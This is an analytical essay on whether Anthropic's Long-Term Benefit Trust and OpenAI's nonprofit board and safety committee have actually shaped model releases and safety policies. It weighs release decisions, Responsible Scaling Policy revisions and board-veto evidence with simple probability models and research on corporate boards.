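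None of this shows that the trustees discussed a particular model with managers. The only evidence outsiders have of that is the account of one person who spoke to the Financial Times. If that account is right, the trustees and managers talked about Mythos Preview while its rollout was still under discussion.

It would help to know whether the trustees had met on their own before hearing the managers' case. Trustees who have already agreed on a position are harder to dismiss than trustees who respond on the spot. Anthropic has not published minutes of either kind of meeting.

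The Trust had only three members in the spring of 2026. Richard Fontaine's background in national security was relevant to a model that could be used as a weapon, but none of the three was a computer security specialist. They probably learned how dangerous the model was from Anthropic's staff.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that "we chose" to release it only to a limited group of people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws. Attackers could use the same model to find the same flaws, so limiting the release gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws that defenders have found with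 Claude, though it doesn't credit them all to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention the trustees, but it doesn't contradict the unnamed person's account, because "we" could include people who gave advice. Anthropic also had a reason to present the decision as its own. It gave the explanation in an announcement of its donations to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safety policies, and used Mythos Preview as an example of why such policies are needed.

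Several things suggest that managers already intended to limit the release:

- They knew about the model's abilities first, and the danger was plain from the test results.
- Project Glasswing needed preparation, because Anthropic had to choose the defenders and arrange their access. Unless the trustees were involved very early, managers were probably planning a limited release before they heard the trustees' advice.
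- Managers had held back a model before. In an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, the chief executive, said Anthropic had kept back the first Claude for about six months because of doubts about its safety. That seems to have happened before the Trust existed.

But limiting the release cost the company revenue, since most customers could not buy its most capable model. Some managers may have wanted a general release, and the trustees' support could have helped those who didn't. It could also have helped Amodei defend the lost revenue to investors. However, nobody has reported a disagreement over the release.

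The trustees may instead have affected the details, for example by asking for fewer organisations to get access or for a longer wait before a wider release. This seems more plausible than a reversal of the whole plan, because managers who agree that a release should be limited can still be unsure how limited it should be. The claim that trustees "encouraged" the rollout is too general to show whether they changed any details.

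The word is some reason to trust the source, because someone who wanted to exaggerate the Trust's power could have said that the trustees insisted on the limits or blocked a general release. But a person close to the talks might work for Anthropic or belong to the Trust, and Anthropic and the Trust both benefited if the trustees looked active in the year the company sold shares to the public.

The claim is graded "reported anonymously" as evidence that the trustees gave advice. It is weaker evidence that they influenced the decision, because the unnamed person is not reported to have said that managers would otherwise have acted differently. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if an internal launch plan from before the talks described a general release.

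### Why encouraging caution proves less than resisting risk

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what managers wanted beforehand. Suppose that in 100 decisions like this one, managers would have chosen a limited release 80 times on their own. The trustees encourage it every time, and the number rises to 90. The trustees then made the difference in 10 of the 90 limited releases, or one in nine. (This assumes that their encouragement never put managers off the idea.)

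Now suppose that managers initially want a general release and would change their minds on their own in only 10 of 100 cases. The trustees object, and the number of limited releases rises to 50. Their objection changed the outcome in 40 of those 50 cases. An outsider sees a limited release in both situations, but it is much better evidence of the trustees' influence in the second.

The real numbers for Mythos Preview are unknown, but it seems closer to the first situation because there are reasons to think that managers already favoured caution. The trustees' advice could have been excellent and still made no difference if the managers had already reached the same view.

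Disagreement also tends to leave better evidence. If managers plan to launch a model and change the plan after the trustees object, people remember the argument. Two groups that agree have less reason to write anything down, and each may later honestly remember suggesting the idea.

Encouragement doesn't require any of the Trust's special powers either, since an outside consultant could have given the same advice. The trustees' advice may carry more weight because they elect most of the directors, but a case in which managers disagreed with them would test that much better. Anthropic didn't announce until 14 April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, so they were probably still a minority for most of the time the company was planning the Mythos rollout.

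### Anthropic's other decisions

For every other known decision to hold back or protect a model, there is a better-supported cause than the Trust.

| Decision | Possible link to the Trust | Better-supported cause | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of the first Claude, before its 2023 release | None (the Trust seems not to have existed yet) | Management's doubts about safety | None |
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The Trust's general oversight | The RSP | Inferred from timing, at most |
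| Limited release of Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | An unnamed person said that trustees encouraged it | Management's concern about hacking | Reported anonymously |
| Withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | The Trust's general oversight | The US government | Inferred from timing, at most |
| Temporary slowdown, late summer 2026 | Ben Bernanke had joined the Trust in July | Senior managers and staff | Inferred from timing |
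| Delay to training, November 2026 | Christopher Stubbs had joined the Trust in October | Amodei's published views | Inferred from timing |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models, announced November 2026 | Stubbs had joined the Trust in October | Weaknesses in the filters against misuse | Inferred from timing |

#### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first version of the RSP in September 2023. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These made the model's weights harder to steal and were meant to stop people using the model to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was.

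The trustees may have supported this, but managers who followed the RSP would have had good reason to do it anyway. Reed Hastings, one of the directors the Trust chose, joined the board that same month. His arrival is weak evidence of the Trust's influence, because designing and testing such protections takes far longer than he had been on the board.

#### The withdrawal in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, attributes this to a dispute with the Trump administration over the products' security. According to the headlines of related stories listed with the article, the White House telephoned Anthropic repeatedly, Anthropic refused to take down Fable 5, and the government then imposed export controls. By 1 July the government had lifted the restriction,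 and Anthropic was restoring access.

This is the clearest example of someone outside Anthropic's management changing whether a model was available. Managers wanted to keep Fable 5 on the market, but the government had it withdrawn. The press reported the phone calls, the refusal and the order within days, whereas no comparable evidence connects the Trust to any release.

The dispute also tested the Trust in a way that Mythos Preview had not, because this time managers were resisting a demand for caution. If the trustees had thought Fable 5 was too dangerous, they could have urged Anthropic to comply before the government forced it to, but there is no report that they did.

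The trustees may simply have agreed with management. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models, and a trustee could reasonably have suspected that the demand was partly political. Amodei himself accepted that governments had a role in such decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, he complained that political institutions move too slowly for AI. According to another headline on 华尔街见闻, from 11 June, he said governments should be able to block or restrict the deployment of high-risk models. Anthropic faced such an intervention days later.

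#### The slowdown in late summer

In mid-August, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down. By 2 September, it had made what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described to Fortune (2026) as "temporary pace changes". Adler considered them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of one-off decisions.

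A change of position within weeks is the kind of event the trustees might have influenced, and Bernanke had joined them in July. But Anthropic instead cited a recent letter, signed by some of its senior leaders and many of its employees, that called for more coordination on the pace of AI development. OpenAI, its main competitor, had also just announced its own slowdown, which made it less risky for Anthropic to follow. Together, these pressures explain most of the change without any influence from the Trust.

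#### The training delay announced on 30 November

Amodei announced the next slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed rules for the whole industry and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment (making a model behave as intended) and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

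Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, whereas such an incident is the best explanation for OpenAI's halt in September.

The essay doesn't mention the Trust or the board in its passage about the delay or in its opening account of how Anthropic balances safety against speed. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided. He also called Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral", meaning that no government or competitor had made the company take them, so the trustees could still have given advice.

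Amodei's own earlier writing explains Anthropic's slowdown better than the trustees' influence does. In September, two months before the slowdown, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months. When he described how Anthropic had weighed AI's risks and benefits since its founding, he mentioned his "co-founders and employees" but not the trustees. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also presented the November essay as a sequel to the September one.

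Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October that the company would not slow down on its own, and would wait for the rest of the industry on everything except admitting outside evaluators. The next month, Anthropic was delaying a model on its own. Something may have changed in between, but it wasn't Stubbs's arrival, because he had joined the Trust before the filing. Or Amodei may have been considering the delay all along. A prospectus is a cautious legal document, and a company selling shares had good reason not to promise investors expensive delays.

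Amodei also wrote in the November essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Of all the decisions since Mythos Preview, this is the closest to what the Trust's founders had in mind, because the company was giving up sales to reduce a danger to the public. It is also the decision that a trustee's objection could most easily have affected, since managers had to judge for themselves how good the filters should be.

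Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observed that Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that are not obvious. The trustees could be a source of that less obvious pressure, but so could a government official, a large customer or a group of senior researchers. In June, the pressure turned out to come from the White House.

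## Have the owners changed a company's safety rules?

The best evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's Trust has changed a company's safety rules comes from 2024, when OpenAI adopted recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee. But Altman was on the committee when it began that work. At Anthropic, the Trust gained new powers over safety reviews in 2026, in the same months that the company loosened its safety framework. Anthropic's record of those changes doesn't show what the trustees advised.

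### Who approves a change to Anthropic's RSP?

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said that changes had to be "approved by the board following consultations with the Long Term Benefit Trust". Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, has a similar rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board then approves it "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Trust). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, has the same rule.

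The company must consult the trustees, but the board can approve a change they oppose. The rule also doesn't let the trustees propose changes. If they wanted a stricter policy, they would have to persuade managers to propose it or elect directors who would press for it.

The table lists every version, based on the change logs that Anthropic (2026) publishes.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
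|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Made tests and safeguards more flexible; ended the board's advance approval of tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added danger thresholds; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Reduced the range of insiders against whom Anthropic must protect its models |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed the general commitment to pause; introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals |
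| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified a threshold; stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Trust new powers over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Let Anthropic show full Risk Reports to fewer staff |

Version 2.0 reduced the board's role. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for directors to approve them in advance. That reason is practical, but the change also gives the trustees less influence over decisions that no longer go to the board, because the Trust acts mainly through the directors it elects.

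Version 2.2 took effect the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people those protections had to stop. The new text also excluded other sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who can access the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. The change may have been reasonable, but it made the standard easier to meet just before a launch. The change log doesn't record what the trustees thought of the change.

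Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 of the rules as the newest (Anthropic, 2026). So the training delay Amodei had announced two days earlier didn't come with a new version.

### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic (2023) called the first RSP "a public commitment to a concrete framework". *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post from that year, quotes the company's explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

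By version 2.2, Anthropic had explicitly promised to compare each model in training with models that already needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until that security was in place. The company also promised to withdraw a released model if it could not reduce the danger with temporary measures, and to delete a model's weights if it could not keep them secure.

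Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They concern models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up:

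- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

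Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise may seldom apply.

Anthropic argued in its defence that if one company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

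Critics thought Anthropic had given up the part of its policy that mattered. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the company "has written itself out of the obligation" to pause as its value rose. Anthropic rewrote the policy in the same month that it raised $30 billion. The essay also describes earlier warnings from SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0 of the policy, and to 1.7 a year later. But the essay acknowledges that the original policy let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

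The research organisation GovAI partly defended the rewrite. According to the essay, GovAI agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it also warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might loosen theirs too.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company can change the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". The November training delay gives both sides some support, because Anthropic slowed down without a rule that forced it to, but managers who choose to pause can also end the pause when they like.

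### What the Trust gained and lost

The same rewrite changed what the trustees hear about and what they can approve.

| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision to deploy a model | Told before the company goes ahead | Told after managers approve a Risk Report | Told after managers approve a Risk Report |
| Decision that relies heavily on marginal risk | No special role | Must approve the Risk Report | Must approve the Risk Report |
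| Choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports | No Risk Reports yet | Consulted | Must approve |
| Starting an outside review | No Risk Reports yet | Only in a special case | Can request one |

Under version 2.2, managers who wanted to deploy a model had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then promptly send it to both bodies. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, so the trustees may hear about an ordinary deployment decision later than they used to.

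In return, the Trust received a new formal right of approval. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this right applies when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the argument that its own model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

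Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help someone make a weapon, and two rivals already sell similar models. If managers argue that their safeguards make the model safe, they can approve the report themselves. But if they mainly argue that withholding the model would achieve little, the trustees can refuse to approve the report.

This is the closest the Trust comes to a veto over a release. Generally, the trustees can only advise or change the directors. Mowshowitz counted it among the "veto points" that seemed most important to him. Risk Reports also cover whether to continue developing AI, so *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* overlooks this clause when it argues that the Trust gained oversight only of models already built, not of the decision to build the next one.

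The power still has serious limits. Managers choose which argument to make, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. It is also unclear how the power would apply to a model Anthropic releases between reports. Because the power is part of the RSP, not the company's charter, the board could remove it after consulting the trustees.

#### Outside reviews

Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. It also required Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risks. Since then, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for the reviewers but has only had to consult the board, which reverses their usual roles.

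Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They and their managers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers' access and independence help trustees who can't judge a technical claim themselves.

However, a review may come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, managers have already approved the report by then. The policy also allows a review that the Trust requests to be private, so outsiders might never learn that the trustees asked for one.

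Version 3.2 took effect 15 days after Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. The trustees may have used their stronger position to ask for these powers. But managers had their own reasons to strengthen the Trust, because the company was about to file for a share sale and critics had just attacked the February rewrite. The Trust's influence on version 3.2 is "inferred from timing".

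### Did the trustees agree to a weaker rule?

A company's decision to weaken a safety rule doesn't show whether its mission-holder agreed. The trustees might have supported the February rewrite, opposed it and lost, or heard about it too late to affect it.

The board could have overruled the trustees. The Trust had chosen at most three of the six directors serving when version 3.0 took effect, so its appointees alone could not have formed a majority against the rewrite. But trustees who strongly objected could have replaced their appointees afterwards, and there is no sign that they did. This is weak evidence that the trustees didn't feel defeated, because they might have objected but not thought the matter worth removing a director over.

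The trustees may also have had little part in it. The Trust had only three members, and Cuéllar had joined just five weeks earlier. The rule required Anthropic to consult them, but that can mean months of discussing early drafts or one meeting about a finished text. Version 3.2 "formalizes" the duty to brief the trustees, which suggests that in February they depended on briefings the policy didn't guarantee.

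It is at least as plausible that the trustees agreed. A trustee who cares only about humanity's long-term benefit could conclude that if the company paused alone, a more careless one would take the lead. In that case the trustees did their job, even if critics think they judged badly.

The trustees might also have bargained. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause, but it gave the Trust a say when Anthropic uses its competitors' behaviour to justify a risk. Anthropic used the same argument to justify dropping the commitment, so trustees who were uneasy about that argument might have asked for this safeguard. If so, the policy became weaker overall but stronger than managers first proposed. An early draft without the approval clause, together with a trustee's written objection, would be good evidence of this.

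Safety rules can also become stricter without the nonprofit's or the Trust's help. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's rules stated more clearly that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic credited this change to readers who had found the earlier language unclear, not to the trustees.

### The SSC's review of OpenAI's rules in 2024

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's firing. Managers made the decisions under it, and the nonprofit's board could reverse them.

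The board created the SSC the following May and gave it 90 days to evaluate and improve the company's safety processes. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness, and Paul Nakasone became a member in June.

In September OpenAI published the committee's recommendations in five areas and said it was adopting them:

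- **Independent governance.** This led to the SSC's new independence and its power to delay a release.
- **Security.** OpenAI would divide up access to internal information more strictly and add staff for round-the-clock security.
- **Transparency.** It would look for more ways to explain its safety work.
- **Outside organisations.** It would seek more independent testing of its models.
- **A single framework.** It would combine its safety and security rules, with clear criteria for launching a model, and the SSC would approve the result.

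The first and last of these changed who had authority. The others mostly expanded work that OpenAI said it was already doing, or promised to explore something, so it is harder to tell whether they changed anything.

This case is better evidence than anything known about the Trust and the RSP, because OpenAI itself credited the committee with the recommendations. It is close to "attributed by a named source". But OpenAI didn't say what managers would have done without the review. The chief executive and five senior employees were on the committee, so some recommendations may have been management's own plans. The proposal for a committee without Altman looks more like the work of independent directors, but he may have accepted it willingly after months of public criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety.

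The committee may also have made recommendations that the board rejected. In May OpenAI had promised to publish an update only on "adopted recommendations".

### The Preparedness Framework in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It simplified the danger levels to "High" and "Critical", and stopped using the framework to track whether models were dangerously persuasive. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic also cited its competitors' behaviour when it made a larger change ten months later.

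The SSC's part in this revision is unclear. In 2024 OpenAI promised that the committee would approve the new combined framework. Under the 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The SSC oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them. If the 2024 promise covered this revision, the committee must have approved the looser terms. Otherwise, managers could have made the change and the committee only let it stand.

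By contrast, the rewrite announced in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, made the rules for training stricter. By then the SSC had the power to require such changes, but OpenAI didn't credit it with them, and the break-in had given managers enough reason to act. Christiano joined the SSC three weeks after the announcement, so he may have influenced the details, but not the decision to rewrite the rules.

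### Who kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI?

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed turning the commercial company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and focus on charitable work. In May 2025 the board reversed this plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

The best-supported explanation for the reversal is the involvement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both officials had a duty to protect charitable assets in their states. They could have gone to court to block the conversion. Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, said the directors decided to keep control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general's offices. He didn't say that the officials had demanded it, but his statement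 is much more direct than any evidence that the nonprofit's directors resisted the original plan.

Formally, the nonprofit made both decisions, since the same board proposed to give up control and then kept it. Some directors may have disliked the first plan from the start and used the officials' concerns to defeat it. If minutes showed that directors opposed the plan before the officials objected, it would be much more likely that the nonprofit influenced the outcome. Others were also pressing the board, including Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and a group of former employees and academics who had asked the attorneys general to intervene.

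The attorneys general still had leverage when they negotiated the October 2025 settlement. OpenAI wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money, and SoftBank, a major investor, could cut its planned investment if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. A long court case would have been expensive even if OpenAI had won.

According to O'Brien, the two officials made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements. California's memorandum names only him and Attorney General Rob Bonta, and he can attend all of the commercial board's meetings. But the SSC had been able to delay releases since its 2024 review, a year before the agreements.

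The attorneys general therefore probably saved the nonprofit's control. They also made the SSC's main safety power, which already existed, harder to take away. Before the settlement, OpenAI could have weakened the SSC by changing its own rules, but doing so afterwards could mean breaking a promise to a state official.

The nonprofit's legal form mattered even if its directors never fought for control. The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI had begun as a charity, and they would have had much less power over a change of control at an ordinary company. Anthropic began as a company with investors, and the public has no known right to enforce the Trust. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its policy required only board approval and consultation with the trustees.

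## What does the absence of a public veto show?

No public record shows OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Anthropic's Trust formally refusing a release that managers wanted. A sceptic would say that a power nobody ever uses probably isn't real. A defender would answer that managers don't propose releases they expect the committee or the trustees to refuse. We would expect to see no public refusals in either case, so their absence only slightly favours the sceptic. How much it does so depends largely on how often a refusal would become public.

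### The published case that the Trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, worried that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could use the "failsafe" to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. They might never need to, because the threat alone could stop the trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked. He also saw little downside for Anthropic in publishing the trust agreement, so he thought the company probably kept it private because the details would look bad.

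Readers of the post disagreed about the word "powerless". One commenter argued that legal and political limits on a power don't abolish it, and would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily block it, for example by a simple majority. They put the chance of that below 5%. Another put the chance that the Trust was powerless at probably more than 10%, and was open to betting on it. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since trustees who can win small disputes but lose large ones are powerless by some definitions and not by others.

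Someone else suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms rather than weak ones, because investors who had watched OpenAI's crisis would not want trustees who could overturn the company's plans. A reply pointed out that Anthropic sometimes boasts about the Trust's independence and some investors' dislike of it. This weakens the suggestion, though a company can boast in general terms and still not want investors to read the details.

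The commenters also argued about whether OpenAI's old board had been powerless to remove Altman. One noted that prediction markets had often put the chance of his return well below 50% during the crisis, and took this as a sign that the firing could have succeeded. The reply was that these odds reflect what traders knew, and the board could have been bound to fail for reasons they couldn't see.

Stein-Perlman's worry about large investors has since become less pressing. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no override, though the private trust agreement may contain one. The trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders and employees acting together than about Amazon or Google.

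### Why both sides expect silence

Stein-Perlman's point about threats is an example of what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions (*Man and His Government*, 1963). People adjust what they do to the response they expect from someone else, so one person can influence another without giving an order. A defender of the SSC says that managers drop a risky plan because they expect trouble from the committee, while in Stein-Perlman's version trustees drop an objection because they expect trouble from stockholders. In either case, outsiders would not see a refusal.

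Political scientists have had the same argument about the US Congress. Many believed that federal agencies had escaped its control, because it held few oversight hearings and paid little attention to their budgets and appointments. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that the evidence would look the same if agencies were obeying Congress. Congress could reward agencies through their budgets, influence who ran them, have its staff watch them informally, and keep public hearings as a threat in case they misbehaved. The better this worked, the fewer hearings Congress would need to hold.

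Weingast and Moran therefore tested whether an agency changed course when its overseers' views changed, since the two theories made different predictions about this. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. They measured the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it using ratings of senators by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group.

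In the years between 1964 and 1976 when the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses. After the 1976 election, most of the subcommittee's members changed. Its average liberalism rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Hostile hearings and sanctions followed in 1979. Weingast and Moran thought the subcommittee had changed too quickly for the FTC to keep up, because the agency still had many cases under way.

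Terry Moe, another political scientist, objected in 1987 that this kind of pattern doesn't prove control. He argued that the theory paid too little attention to the agency's own aims and to other influences on it, such as the president and the courts. An agency and its overseers can shift in the same direction because the same events affect both. Similarly, an AI company's committee and managers might both be cautious because of the same alarming test result.

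Moe's objection doesn't refute the point about hearings, since rare use of a power still fits both theories. But it means that a defender of the SSC or the Trust can't simply assume that managers are holding back for fear of a refusal. Managers must first have a fair idea of what the committee or the trustees would refuse, and must believe that they would actually refuse it. The reversal of Altman's firing and the months in which the Trust left a board seat empty are reasons to doubt that belief.

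### How much silence should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a mission-holder (OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's Trust) is effective or powerless. An effective one sometimes forces managers to change a decision, and a powerless one never does. Three numbers determine how much the silence should matter:

- **n** is the number of decisions so far.
- **d** is the chance that an effective mission-holder forces a change in any one of them.
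- **v** is the chance that a forced change becomes public.

If the mission-holder is effective, each decision has a d × v chance of producing a publicly known forced change, so the chance of seeing none in n decisions is (1 − dv)^n. If it is powerless, the chance of seeing none is 1. If we start from even odds and see none, the probability that the mission-holder is effective becomes (1 − dv)^n divided by 1 + (1 − dv)^n.

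For 15 decisions, with d at 0.05 and v at 0.2, the probability of silence is 0.99^15, or 0.86, if the mission-holder is effective. Dividing 0.86 by 1.86 gives 46%, so the reader's belief that the mission-holder is effective falls only from 50% to 46%. If every forced change became public (v = 1), the probability of silence would be 0.46 and the belief would fall to 32%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the next table shows the results for other values. Each cell starts from a 50% probability that the mission-holder is effective and gives the updated probability after 15 silent decisions.

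| Chance of a forced change (d) | v = 0.05 | v = 0.2 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 49% | 46% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 48% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 46% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 42% | 17% |

The formula uses only the product of d and v, so they count equally, but in practice v matters more because it is harder to estimate. Research on company boards gives a rough idea of d, whereas v could be almost anything between 0 and 1. When v is very low, the absence of a public veto provides almost no evidence, whatever the value of d.

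Each additional silent decision adds only a little evidence that the mission-holder is powerless. With d at 0.05 and v at 0.2, 69 silent decisions would have to pass before the silence was half as likely under an effective mission-holder as under a powerless one. If every forced change became public, 14 would be enough.

The formula also assumes that each forced change has an independent chance of becoming public, but a company is more likely to treat them all the same way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company hides every forced change and a 20% chance that it hides none. The average v is still 0.2, but the probability of silence rises to 0.89, and the reader's belief falls only to 47%.

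A reader's initial estimate can easily matter more than the absence of a public veto. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that few boards are very effective and that outsiders often can't tell which ones are, so people should expect "quite mediocre" oversight until they have good evidence of something better. A reader who accepts this and starts at 20% ends at 18% with the original inputs, so their scepticism comes almost entirely from what they believed beforehand.

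The absence of a public veto doesn't support the defender's case either. If managers always correctly predict what the mission-holder would refuse, the mission-holder never has to force a change, so d is zero and the reader's estimate stays at 50%. To justify a higher estimate, the defender needs other evidence that managers are adjusting their plans.

### How often do real boards refuse?

Board minutes are usually private, but *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on a year of them from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. For more than half of the 2,459 items they dealt with, the directors only heard an update.

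When the directors did vote, they went against management outright in 0.9% of cases and partly in another 1.5%, which comes to 2.5% with rounding, or one decision in 40. On business matters, which are probably the closest to a model release, the figure was 1%. The paper's summary gives 3.3% for disagreement with the chief executive, but the main text uses that number for votes that were not unanimous.

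A value of 0.05 for d is therefore twice the overall rate in these minutes and five times the rate for business matters. At the overall rate, there is a 68% chance that 15 decisions pass without a refusal, so even someone who could read every page of the minutes would probably find none.

An AI company's mission-holder could have a higher d. Many of the Israeli decisions were routine, while the SSC exists to look at dangerous models. Israeli law also required these companies to operate on business considerations, like firms with no government shareholder, so directors and managers had broadly the same goal. The SSC and the Trust have a duty to the public that could conflict with profit. But the Israeli directors received only a fixed fee for each meeting, so their pay didn't depend on the companies' profits, and they still rarely voted against management.

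A formal veto is one of the rarest things a board does, and the minutes show that directors also intervene in milder ways. They asked for more information or a further update on 8% of items and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal in a vote. Kolter's testimony that the SSC delayed models by asking for more data fits this pattern.

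Two budget disputes show how a board can disagree with a chief executive without voting against him. In both, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One board made him draw up a new one. The other approved the budget unchanged after its chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. The second case supports the sceptic, because the directors had a clear legal power and a firm opinion but still backed down.

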